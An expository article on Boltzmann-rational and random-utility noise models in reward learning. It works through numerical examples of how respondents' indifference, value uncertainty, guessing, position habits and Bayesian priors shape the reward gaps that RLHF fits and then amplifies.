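# Boltzmann-rational and random-utility noise models in reward learning when respondents are uncertain

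## The noise models, and the ways a respondent can be unsure

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people value from their feedback. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to shape how language models behave. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, a program that assigns a number to any output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

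Many of these preferences come from asking a person, the respondent, which of two options is better (work on language models uses "annotator" or "rater"). Turning the answers into numbers requires a noise model, which is an assumption about how respondents produce their answers. The usual noise models come from twentieth-century psychology and economics. They assume that each option has a fixed utility for the respondent, a number for how good it is by the respondent's own standards, and that answers that don't match the utilities result from a random disturbance. This assumption fits poorly when the respondent does not know which option is better. Explaining why requires describing the models and distinguishing the several things that "not knowing" can mean.

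### One comparison question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace a twelve-year-old boiler. A respondent sees two responses, A recommending repair and B recommending replacement, and clicks A.

Suppose also that the reward model, partway through training, gives both responses a reward of 0.4. The reward gap, r(A) − r(B), is zero. The standard training rule turns the gap into a predicted probability of the answer "A":

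P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the gap. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Here the gap is zero, so the probability is one half and the penalty is 0.69. If the gap had been 2 in favour of A, the probability would have been 0.88 and the penalty 0.13. If it had been 2 in favour of B, the penalty would have been 2.13. Training changes the reward model to lower the average penalty over all comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives this as the standard rule for RLHF. For the boiler question, training raises r(A) relative to r(B), and the step is larger when the predicted probability of A was lower.

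The calculation uses only the respondent's click. The record is "A over B" whether the respondent is a heating engineer who saw at once that A was right or someone who knows nothing about boilers and liked A's tone.

### One recipe for the models

The logistic function in that rule is not arbitrary. It falls out of a recipe that yields most of the models in this area. Give each option X a fixed utility u(X), add a random term e(X), and let the respondent pick the option with the highest total. Economists call any model of this form a random utility model. With two options, A wins when u(A) + e(A) exceeds u(B) + e(B), so

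P(A over B) = P( e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B) )

Only the difference in utility affects the choice probabilities, so adding 100 to every option's utility leaves them unchanged. The distribution of the random terms determines how fast the probability of choosing A rises from one half towards one as A's utility advantage grows.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used the normal distribution. He started from the observation that one person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. The impression that a specimen makes, he concluded, fluctuates around a most common value. He gave the standard deviation of these fluctuations a name, the specimen's discriminal dispersion. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two dispersions and c for the correlation between the fluctuations. The difference between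 two normal variables is itself normal, so

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)² − 2·c·s(A)·s(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The correlation has a homely meaning in Thurstone's account. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens at once, which makes c positive, while a contrast effect, where a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, makes it negative. In the simplest version, his Case V, the correlation is zero and all dispersions are equal, and the denominator shrinks to s√2. Thurstone recommended that version only for rather coarse work. With s set to 1, a utility difference of 1 gives A a 76% chance.

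Now swap the normal distribution for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long right tail, for which P(e < x) = exp(−exp(−x)). The derivation is short. Let d stand for u(A) − u(B), and suppose that e(A) comes out at some value t. Then A wins if e(B) is below d + t, which has probability exp(−exp(−(d + t))). To get the overall chance, average this over t, weighting by the Gumbel density exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)). If we substitute s = exp(−t), the average becomes the integral of exp(−s·(1 + exp(−d))) for s from zero to infinity, and that integral is

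P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and with rewards in place of utilities it is the training rule of the boiler example. A utility difference of 1 now gives A a 73% chance of winning. After a change of units, the model's curve stays within one percentage point of the curve for Thurstone's Case V everywhere. In the second form of the equation, each option has a strength, exp(u), and its chance of winning is proportional to that strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

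The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same rule in 1959 without mentioning noise. He assumed as an axiom that the relative odds of two options stay the same when further options become available. It follows that an option's chance of being chosen, in a set of any size, is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that Gumbel noise produces exactly these probabilities. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden adds the converse that, if the random terms are independent and all have the same distribution, only the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's rule. (McFadden calls it "Weibull", a name that now usually belongs to another distribution.) The rule owed much of its success to convenience. Normal noise gives no simple formula for more than two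 options, and McFadden judged the computation impractical beyond four with the standard methods of his day.

Boltzmann rationality, the name most common in reward learning, is Luce's rule with one extra number. For a choice set C,

P(X chosen from C) = exp(β·u(X)) / (sum of exp(β·u(Y)) over all Y in C)

The number β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the respondent picks at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the best option. If two options differ in utility by 1, the respondent picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. β is one over the scale of the Gumbel noise terms, so a higher β means less noise. Answers alone determine only the product of β and the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β changes no probability.

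The rule also covers choices among more than two responses. If three responses have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the odds between the first two are the same as if the third were absent. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat almost every kind of feedback as a choice from some set, an idea they credit to Jeon and co-workers (2020). For instance, someone who watches a robot and can press its stop button is choosing among all the moments at which they could press it and never pressing it at all. Once the modeller has listed what the person could have done, the same formula applies.

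Luce's axiom is known to handle near-duplicate options badly. In McFadden's illustration, people split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. One would expect half of them still to want the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles, but Luce's rule gives the pony a probability of one third. The same problem arises when a respondent ranks several responses and two of them are nearly identical.

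### What the random term stands for

The derivation cannot establish what e(X) is, because the same formula also follows from arguments that involve no noise. Luce's axiom is one such argument. Another, which Kaufmann and colleagues report from Jeon and co-workers, assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A good fit between the formula and a set of answers is therefore weak evidence about what went on in the respondent's head. People who use the formula have still interpreted the random term, and their interpretations differ by field.

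In econometrics, the noise term often represents what the analyst cannot observe. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on Monday but drives on Tuesday because she has a heavy parcel to deliver. If the transport survey doesn't record parcels, her behaviour looks partly random to the analyst, even though she knew what she wanted on both days. Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, give two possible explanations for random-looking choices. Either the decision-maker follows a random rule or the analyst lacks information, and the slides place random utility models under the second. Citing Charles Manski's *The structure of random utility models* (1977), they list what may be missing, including unrecorded attributes, tastes that vary from person to person and measurement errors.

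McFadden found this reading attractive because it lets an economist keep the classical assumption that people know what they want and choose it. In this reading, a single person draws a fresh set of utilities before each choice and then picks the best option. This is formally equivalent to picking people at random from a population whose members have fixed but different utilities, and asking each of them one question. The economist can therefore attribute all the randomness to the sampling. In a later recollection in Access Magazine, McFadden describes his choice probabilities this way, as the product of a distribution of tastes.

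Reward learning usually uses the other interpretation, in which the random term is the person's error. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a human who perceives the utilities "in a perturbed way". In their account, β reflects the labeler's precision, and a β near zero means the labeler is highly irrational. They also describe a variant, from Christiano and co-workers (2017), in which the person follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. The aim is to recover the fixed utilities, and the noise is a nuisance that more data should average away.

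The two readings differ in what would reduce the noise. Adding a column for parcels to the transport survey would make the commuter more predictable without changing anything about her. An error-prone respondent would need a different remedy, perhaps rest. Both readings can be true at once. *Dissecting the random component of utility* argues that differences in taste are only one component of the variability analysts don't observe, and that the size of the random part is unlikely to be constant across people or even within one person.

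Neither reading represents the respondent's own doubt. In both, the respondent has a definite total for each option when answering and chooses the option with the larger one. The commuter has no doubts about the parcel. The error-prone respondent has the wrong total, but the model doesn't represent them as unsure of it. In the boiler question, by contrast, the advice to repair saves the user a great deal of money if the heat exchanger is sound and wastes a great deal if it has cracked. A respondent who cannot tell which is the case gives some weight to A being much better and some to B being much better. Representing this doubt would require the respondent's own probability distribution over u(A) − u(B), but the standard models include only the utilities and the distribution of the noise.

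Thurstone came closest to modeling an unsure respondent. In his account, an ambiguous specimen has a large dispersion because the same observer finds it excellent on one occasion and poor on another. He wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the dispersion had proved useful for describing the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of a stimulus. But this ambiguity shows up only across occasions. On any one occasion, the observer has an impression of A and an impression of B and must report which is greater, without the option of answering "equal". Thurstone conceded that people probably do not judge very small differences strictly by their sign, but he expected the effect to be minor and left it out.

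The random term e can represent doubt along with other sources of variation in answers, and a model built this way may predict answers quite well. But reward learning aims to recover utilities, and respondents with different utilities can give identical answers. A respondent who thinks the two boiler recommendations equally good could answer exactly as one who fears that either might be a costly mistake, even though they differ in what they value.

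### Four states behind the same answer

"Unsure" covers at least four conditions, and the differences between them matter for nearly everything that follows.

The simplest way to be unsure is *indifference*, where the respondent judges the two options equally good. An example is a shopper choosing between two cartons of the same milk with the same date. The shopper has nothing more to find out, and the smallest advantage to either carton, such as a dent in the other, would settle the choice. The standard models describe only this kind of unsureness correctly, by setting u(A) equal to u(B).

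Under *value uncertainty*, one option may be much better for the respondent, but they do not know which. Suppose a diner with a shellfish allergy has a menu in a language they cannot read, and one of the two specials contains prawns. The two dishes differ greatly in utility for the diner, who would pay well for a translation. A small discount on one dish would matter little to them.

In *indecision*, the respondent has no ranking of the two options, not even a tie, because they cannot be compared on one scale. Suppose someone with a free year must choose between looking after an ageing parent and attending a music school. They may know everything about both options and still be undecided. If the school added a modest bursary, the choice would be no easier. This is the usual sign that the options were not tied, since a modest bursary would have broken a tie. Philosophers disagree about whether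 such cases are real or are only value uncertainty about very hard questions. If they are real, they are a problem for the first step of a noise model, which gives each option a number on a common scale.

Finally, a *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Suppose a pollster asks a passer-by which of two drafts of a drainage by-law is better. The passer-by has never thought about drainage, but says "the first one" because the pollster asked. Unlike the person with the free year, who weighed the options without reaching a verdict, the passer-by has not weighed them at all.

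All four states can produce a 50/50 split when many people in the same state answer the same question. The shoppers reach left about as often as right. The diners guess, and half of them guess wrong. The people with a free year choose one path or the other when they have to. The passers-by might all say "the first one", but if the pollster swaps the order of the drafts between interviews, each draft gets half the answers. At any β above zero, the Bradley-Terry model produces an even split only when the utilities are equal, so fitting it to any of these data sets treats the respondents as indifferent, like the shoppers choosing between identical milk.

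The boiler question could produce all four states. A heating engineer may see that both recommendations are sound and be indifferent between them. A layperson may know that one of them could be bad advice. A third respondent finds A more candid and B kinder, and has no way to weigh candour against kindness. A fourth is on the two-hundredth question of the day and has stopped reading. Their choices might split evenly between A and B, and the recorded clicks would not show which respondent was in which state.

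### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

An even split can also arise when nobody is unsure. Dong and colleagues give each annotator their own utilities and their own probability of preferring one response to the other. They average these probabilities over all annotators, and the reward model fits its rewards to this pooled probability. Suppose that in one pool of a hundred respondents, each has a 50% chance of choosing A. In another pool of a hundred, fifty firmly prefer A and choose it 98% of the time, while the other fifty firmly prefer B and choose A 2% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing A is 50% in both.

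If each respondent answers once, no amount of data can distinguish the two pools because, by McFadden's equivalence, a population of people who waver can generate exactly the same answers as a population of people who differ from one another. Thurstone saw part of this problem. He derived his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times (his Case I) and treated applying it to a group, in which each judge sees each pair once (Case II), as a further assumption. He considered that assumption safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices". Groups do split in that way on questions of politics or manners, which language-model respondents see fairly often.

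Asking each person the same question again helps separate disagreement from wavering. Nearly everyone in the second pool would repeat their first answer, while half of the first pool would change theirs. Repetition is less useful for detecting doubt, because a doubtful person may still answer consistently. The diner who cannot read the menu may habitually order the item at the top, and would then answer as consistently as someone who knows which item is the prawns.

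## How a fitted model turns unsure answers into rewards

A single answer to the boiler question changes the reward model slightly. To see where training ends up, suppose the question gets 400 answers, 300 for A and 100 for B. For this pair, fitting determines only the reward gap g = r(A) − r(B). The predicted probability of answer A is σ(g), where σ is the logistic function.

### From answers to a gap

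The likelihood of a gap is the probability that it gives to the answers that actually came in. If the answers are independent, their probabilities multiply:

L(g) = σ(g)³⁰⁰ · (1 − σ(g))¹⁰⁰

Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the g that makes this product largest. It is easier to take logarithms first, which turns the product into a sum:

log L(g) = 300·log σ(g) + 100·log(1 − σ(g))

Minus this sum, divided by 400, is the average penalty that training tries to lower, so training a reward model and maximising the likelihood are the same task. The slope of the sum with respect to g is 300 − 400·σ(g). It reaches zero when σ(g) = 300/400, that is, when the predicted probability of "A" equals the observed frequency. Solving for g gives

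g = log(300/100) = 1.10

If k of n answers favor A, the fitted reward gap is log(k/(n − k)), the log-odds of the choice frequency. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states that if people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of their underlying choice probabilities equal the reward difference.

The standard error of the estimated gap comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood and equals 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of answers and p is the choice frequency. Here it is 0.12, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.87 to 1.33.

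A real reward model is a neural network that scores every response, so it cannot set each reward gap separately, but the same principle applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

### Errors carry all the information about size

The fitted gap is 1.10 because 100 of the 400 answers were for B. If all 400 had been for A, the likelihood would have kept rising with g, and no finite gap would have maximized it. Nobody reported how much better A was, so the fit estimates it from how often people chose B.

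That inference depends on the assumed noise. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 2, the same 75% frequency implies a utility difference of 0.55. Under Thurstone's Case V with a dispersion of 1, it implies 0.95. These assumptions mostly just change the unit of utility, but others also change how preferences compare with one another. In the variant where people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a frequency of 75% gives a utility difference of 1.25 and a frequency of 94% gives 4.49, compared with 1.10 and 2.75 in the plain model. The same answers therefore make the stronger preference 3.6 times the weaker one in the variant and 2.5 times in the plain model. At 95%, the variant has no finite solution.

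Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat the random term in the random utility model as each annotator's personal bias, so a reward gap of 1 means an advantage of one unit on the scale of those biases. The noise is more commonly read as one person's error, which makes the unit the size of that person's errors. Under either reading, the fitted reward gap is small when the rate of "wrong" answers is high, but an unsure respondent gives such answers for reasons other than the options being close.

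### A tie that nobody reported

Now suppose the 400 answers split evenly. The fitted gap is log(200/200) = 0, with a standard error of 1/√(400 · ¼) = 0.1. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, which corresponds to choice probabilities between 45% and 55%. By the usual standards, this is a precise finding that the options are about equally good.

Suppose the answers came from diners who have a shellfish allergy and can't read the menu. The two dishes differ greatly in utility for each diner, but the interval excludes any large difference. Asking 40,000 such diners would shrink the standard error to 0.01 and leave the estimate at the same wrong value.

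In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer is most informative about the difference in value between two options when the choice probability p is one half, because the Fisher information, p·(1 − p), is largest there. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows why this can mislead. In Xing's model, the log-odds of an answer are the true difference in value multiplied by an attention factor β, plus a default tendency unrelated to value. A comparison can then be hard because the options are close in value, or because someone with limited time and knowledge can't see the difference. If β = 0 and there is no default tendency, the choice probability is always one half, but the answers carry no information about the difference.

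Xing also derives how many answers it takes to identify the better option. If one option is better by 1 unit and we accept a 5% chance of naming the wrong one, we need at least 4 answers at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1. These figures assume that we know β. If we don't, a nearly even split of answers fits a small difference with a high β and a large difference with a low β equally well.

Some direct evidence shows that apparent ties can hide preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators scored responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale and also compared them in pairs. When two responses had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Some of this must be due to the coarseness of a five-point scale, but it does show that equal scores from one kind of question are weak evidence of equal value.

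### A strong preference that comes and goes

Consider a respondent who can judge a question properly only half the time. When they can, they pick A with probability 0.95. Otherwise they guess. Their overall chance of picking A is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

and the fitted gap is log(0.725/0.275) = 0.97. The answers they give when they can judge the question imply a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Guessing has shrunk the gap to a third of its proper size.

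The fitted model shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. For this respondent, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.47. However strong the preference, they pick A at most 75% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.10, and strong preferences all end up with fitted gaps close to that limit. A developer who noticed the problem and tripled all the rewards would restore the gap of 2.94 but inflate the gap of 1 to 1.41.

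A second respondent might have a steady, mild preference for A and also choose it 72.5% of the time. For them, 0.97 is the right reward difference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, discuss a similar case, an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They accept that this can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible when the variation comes from legitimate considerations that matter more in some contexts than in others. They object that random utility models do not distinguish this case from answers that reflect no preference, or from answers that depend on the wording or order of the options. This objection applies well to the respondent who guesses half the time, since none of that person's answers expresses a weak preference.

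### A habit that looks like a value

A respondent with no opinion may still favor whichever option comes first. If they pick it 65% of the time and the survey always lists A first, the fitted reward gap is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in favor of A. With 400 answers, this is almost six standard errors from zero, so the gap would be statistically significant even though the respondent has no preference for A.

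Randomising the order removes the bias. A wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, so it wins 50% overall and the fitted reward gap goes to zero. But the habitual answers are still in the data, where they now count as evidence for a tie. If the respondent has a strong preference when they do read the options, these answers shrink the gap just as guessing would.

Such habits can be small in human annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a difference of 5.1 percentage points in favour of the second response, which would produce a reward gap of about 0.1, and part of the difference may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Language models, which developers also use as respondents, can have much stronger habits. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the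 second response more than 60% of the time, although the order was random. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which covers 27 runs with language models as judges, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and position decided 40% of the items in the median run. If the order were fixed, a 92% habit would produce a reward gap of about 2.4, close to the correct gap for the strong preference in the previous example.

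Shuffling cannot correct for habits tied to the response itself, such as favouring the longer or more confident one. Xing shows that if the habit works like a fixed bonus for each response, and attention is the same for all pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits the answers perfectly. The fitted reward then equals β times the true value plus the bonus, and a developer could not detect the bonus from the quality of the fit.

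Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets of ratings, where a person scores one item at a time. In the first, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to explain by a change of values. In the second, people rated how harmful prompts were, and annotators with above-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around shared values, removing it should not have moved the average so much. But this is a correlation, and the inconsistent annotators may simply have held more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce a better reward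 model.

### One answer per pair

All these calculations assumed hundreds of answers to one question, but the training data for reward models rarely include that many. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the outputs of two language models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a given response typically takes part in just one comparison.

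With a single answer for A, the penalty falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so a model free to set the gap can always lower the penalty by widening the gap.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the consequence in an example with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one with option 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the fitted reward of option 3 exceeds that of option 1 without limit, despite the other 1,000 comparisons. The example assumes that the respondent errs only at the rate the model implies. If the respondent guessed instead, the probability of this outcome would rise to one half.

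In practice, two things limit the gap, and neither depends on how sure the respondent was. One is early stopping, since Lambert reports that developers usually pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting. The other is that the network scores similar responses similarly, so the gap for one pair also depends on the answers to similar pairs. Suppose a thousand different boiler questions each get one guess. A network that can memorise each pair, and that trains for long enough, will turn the guesses into a thousand large gaps, about half of them in the wrong direction. A network that treats the pairs as alike will average the guesses and settle near zero. The same doubt can therefore become either extreme confidence or a confident tie, depending on the network's capacity and when training stops.

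Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded answers with the model's own predicted probabilities during training, which stops a rare comparison from pushing its reward gap to infinity. The softened answers reflect the model's predictions and how often each pair came up, not the respondent's doubt.

### What optimisation does with the gap

When developers adjust a language model to the learned rewards, the usual objective, as Lambert describes it, is the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If this optimisation succeeds completely, its result has a simple form, which Zhu and colleagues give for a small set of options. The new probability of producing option X is proportional to

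(starting probability of X) × exp(λ·r(X))

where λ is larger the weaker the penalty. The odds of A against B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp(λ·g). The table shows how often the adjusted model would produce A if it started at 50%.

| Where the gap came from | Fitted gap | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who could not tell which was better | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
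| Strong preference for A, half the answers guesses | 0.97 | 73% | 87% | 99% |
| Strong preference for A, no guessing | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| No opinion, A always listed first | 0.62 | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| One answer for A, gap pushed without limit | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reward gap of zero leaves the starting behaviour unchanged, so a model that gave the harmful boiler advice 80% of the time before training would still give it 80% of the time afterwards. But the fitted gap for a tie is never exactly zero, and strong optimisation magnifies the error. If two answers start at 50% each, a sampling error of 0.1 in the gap raises the favoured answer's share to 62% at λ = 5 and to 88% at λ = 20.

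Guessing mainly does harm when optimisation is gentle. At λ = 2, the adjusted model still produces the worse response about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 360 if the answers had reflected the preference without any guessing. Strong optimisation almost eliminates this loss, but it turns a mild habit of clicking on the first item into a nearly fixed policy. When the reward gap is fitted to a single answer with no limit on its size, the adjusted model always produces the option that won, even if the answer was a guess.

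### Is the order enough?

As optimisation gets stronger, errors in the size of a gap therefore matter less and errors in its sign matter more. Sun and colleagues defend the standard models with a similar argument. If a system writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged. They conclude that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true utilities would, even if the exact choice probabilities are wrong, and so a developer could even replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win.

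For this argument, Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator is right at least half the time, and more often as the difference in utility grows. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone respondents satisfy this assumption, and so does the respondent who guesses half the time. They prove that a model which agrees with the annotations also mostly agrees with the true order, but the proof also requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. In their own illustration, with normally distributed utilities, annotators are right on 67% to 84% of pairs on average, depending on their skill and the variety of the responses. On the plainest reading of that illustration, I calculate that between about 40% and 90% of the pairs fall short of the 90% requirement.

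The fitted order can still be correct without the guarantee. If one pair gets many answers and respondents are right 60% of the time, the majority is right and so is the sign of the gap. With many options, if every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their total number of wins. If the same amount of guessing also affects every pair, the better of two options still does better against each opponent, so it wins more in total and ranks higher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some experimental support. Noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the trend predicted by the paper's theory, though slightly less closely. But the experimenters drew this noise from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so the test covers only errors that become rarer as the gap grows.

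Doubt need not follow that pattern, and Xing constructs a case where it does not. Options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between A and C is the largest, but it is hard to see, while the difference between B and C is obvious. With one choice of numbers, and 100 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are these:

| Pair | Wins for the better option | Wins for the worse option |
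|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

In every comparison, most respondents chose the better option. Yet A has 120 wins overall and B has 128, and the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A system that optimises this reward will choose B over A, although A is better and most respondents chose it over B. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not change the result.

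If rewards could reproduce all the log-odds, the log-odds would sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Here they sum to 2. Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores fits these votes exactly. However, the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling different users and prompts could also have caused it. The result supports the defence fairly well for ranking whole language models. It is weaker evidence about individual responses, where one pair may differ in tone and the next in a fact that few respondents can check.

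Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model that learns by gradual adjustment can train extremely slowly if the rewards of the responses it currently produces vary too little, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. For two equally likely responses, the variance of the reward is a quarter of the squared gap, so if respondents' guessing shrinks a gap from 2.94 to 0.97, the variance falls to about a ninth. A developer can offset uniform shrinkage by multiplying all rewards by a constant. Shrinkage is harder to correct when it affects only the questions that respondents found difficult, and training will then change the language model least on those questions.

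The defence does not apply when respondents are right exactly half the time, because their answers contain no order to preserve. It fails when an unsure person relies on a mistaken guess and is wrong more often than right, because more answers then make the wrong order look more certain.

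## When an unsure person leans on a prior guess or a default

A respondent can reach a mistaken guess by sensible reasoning. In the standard noise models, respondents still choose the better option more than half the time. In a rival account, people have only imperfect signals of their own utility from an option, such as the memory of one past experience, and they combine these signals with a prior guess about options of that kind. The less they know about an option, the more the guess counts and the closer their estimate moves to the average.

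### A better option that loses

Suppose a film service asks people whether they would rather watch a documentary or a thriller. Their true utility is 2 for documentaries and 1 for thrillers, but each person has seen twelve thrillers and only one documentary. Each film leaves an impression of its genre, which equals the genre's true utility plus an independent normal error with variance 3. The average impression has a variance of 3/12 = 0.25 for thrillers and 3 for documentaries, so the respondents know thrillers much better.

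Before seeing any film in a genre, they expect its utility to be 0, with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule tells them how to combine this guess with a signal x. When all the distributions are normal, the result is a weighted average:

estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·(prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

| | Documentary | Thriller |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2 | 1 |
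| Signal variance | 3 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the signal, w | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Average estimate | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The estimates differ between respondents because they saw different films. The variance of the estimates is w² times the signal variance, or 0.19 for documentaries and 0.16 for thrillers. The documentary estimate minus the thriller estimate has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The share of respondents who choose the documentary is therefore Φ(−0.3/0.59) = 0.305, even though the documentary is better for all of them. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of log(0.305/0.695) = −0.8, while the true difference is +1. With 400 answers, the 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to −0.6, so the data seem to give clear evidence that thrillers are better.

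The prior guess causes the reversal. If the same respondents ignored it and picked the genre with the higher signal, 71% would choose the documentary. A model that gives documentaries a larger spread but includes no prior would also predict that most respondents choose the better option.

These respondents are still not irrational, because using the prior is the better policy overall. If people choose between many pairs of genres whose true utilities follow the prior distribution, and they have seen one genre in each pair once and the other a dozen times, those who use the prior pick the better genre 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who go by the signals alone. But using the prior fails for unfamiliar options that happen to be unusually good, which are also the options a developer would most like a reward model to find.

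The fitted gap also depends on what the respondents expected. If they had expected an average genre to be worth 2 instead of 0, 91% would have chosen the documentary and the fitted gap would have been +2.3, even though the films and their true utilities were the same.

### Natenzon's Bayesian probit

*Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) presents a general model of this kind, the Bayesian probit. The decision-maker starts with the same normal prior for every option, receives a normally distributed signal about each one, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the highest estimate. All signals are equally precise, but they can be correlated, and the correlation represents how easy two options are to compare. If two signals share most of their error, the shared error cancels in the comparison, so the decision-maker can tell which option is better while knowing little about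 how good either one is.

With two options, the prior drops out. It pulls both estimates toward the same average by the same proportion, so the option with the higher signal still has the higher estimate. If v is the variance of each signal and c their correlation,

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / √(2·v·(1 − c)) )

which is Thurstone's law with equal dispersions. Pairwise answers from such a person would give the right order, and no test on those answers could detect the prior. The documentary lost because its signal was less precise than the thriller's, and the Bayesian probit leaves that possibility out.

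With three options, the prior matters even when the signals are equally precise. In the earlier boiler question, response A recommends repair and response B recommends replacement. If a third response, C, copies B but gets a sum wrong, a respondent who knows nothing about boilers can't compare A with B but can see that B is better than C. If the three utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, learning only that B beats C raises the expected utility of B to 0.56 and lowers that of C to −0.56, while A stays at 0. The respondent, who was undecided between A and B, now picks B.

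Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and no random utility model can produce it. In those models, adding C doesn't change the totals for A and B. Anyone who preferred A to B still does, so adding C can reduce support for B but not increase it. Natenzon explains the effect as an imperfectly informed person's best response to how easily the options can be compared. His model also accounts for the compromise effect, in which an option gains support by being the middle one in a set. He uses data on frogs' mate choices to illustrate that the model can outperform the random utility framework.

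Natenzon argues that an analyst can still recover stable preferences from choices that shift with the context in this way. In reward learning, a response can rise in a ranking of several responses because a worse version of it was in the batch, and a reward model that uses Luce's rule would count the rise as extra utility.

### How far doubtful answers move toward a default

The calculations so far assume that people lean on a guess when they are unsure. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, the economists Enke and Graeber (2023) measured how people's answers change with their doubt. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's subjective uncertainty about which decision is best by their own standards. This covers both not knowing their own tastes and having trouble with the arithmetic.

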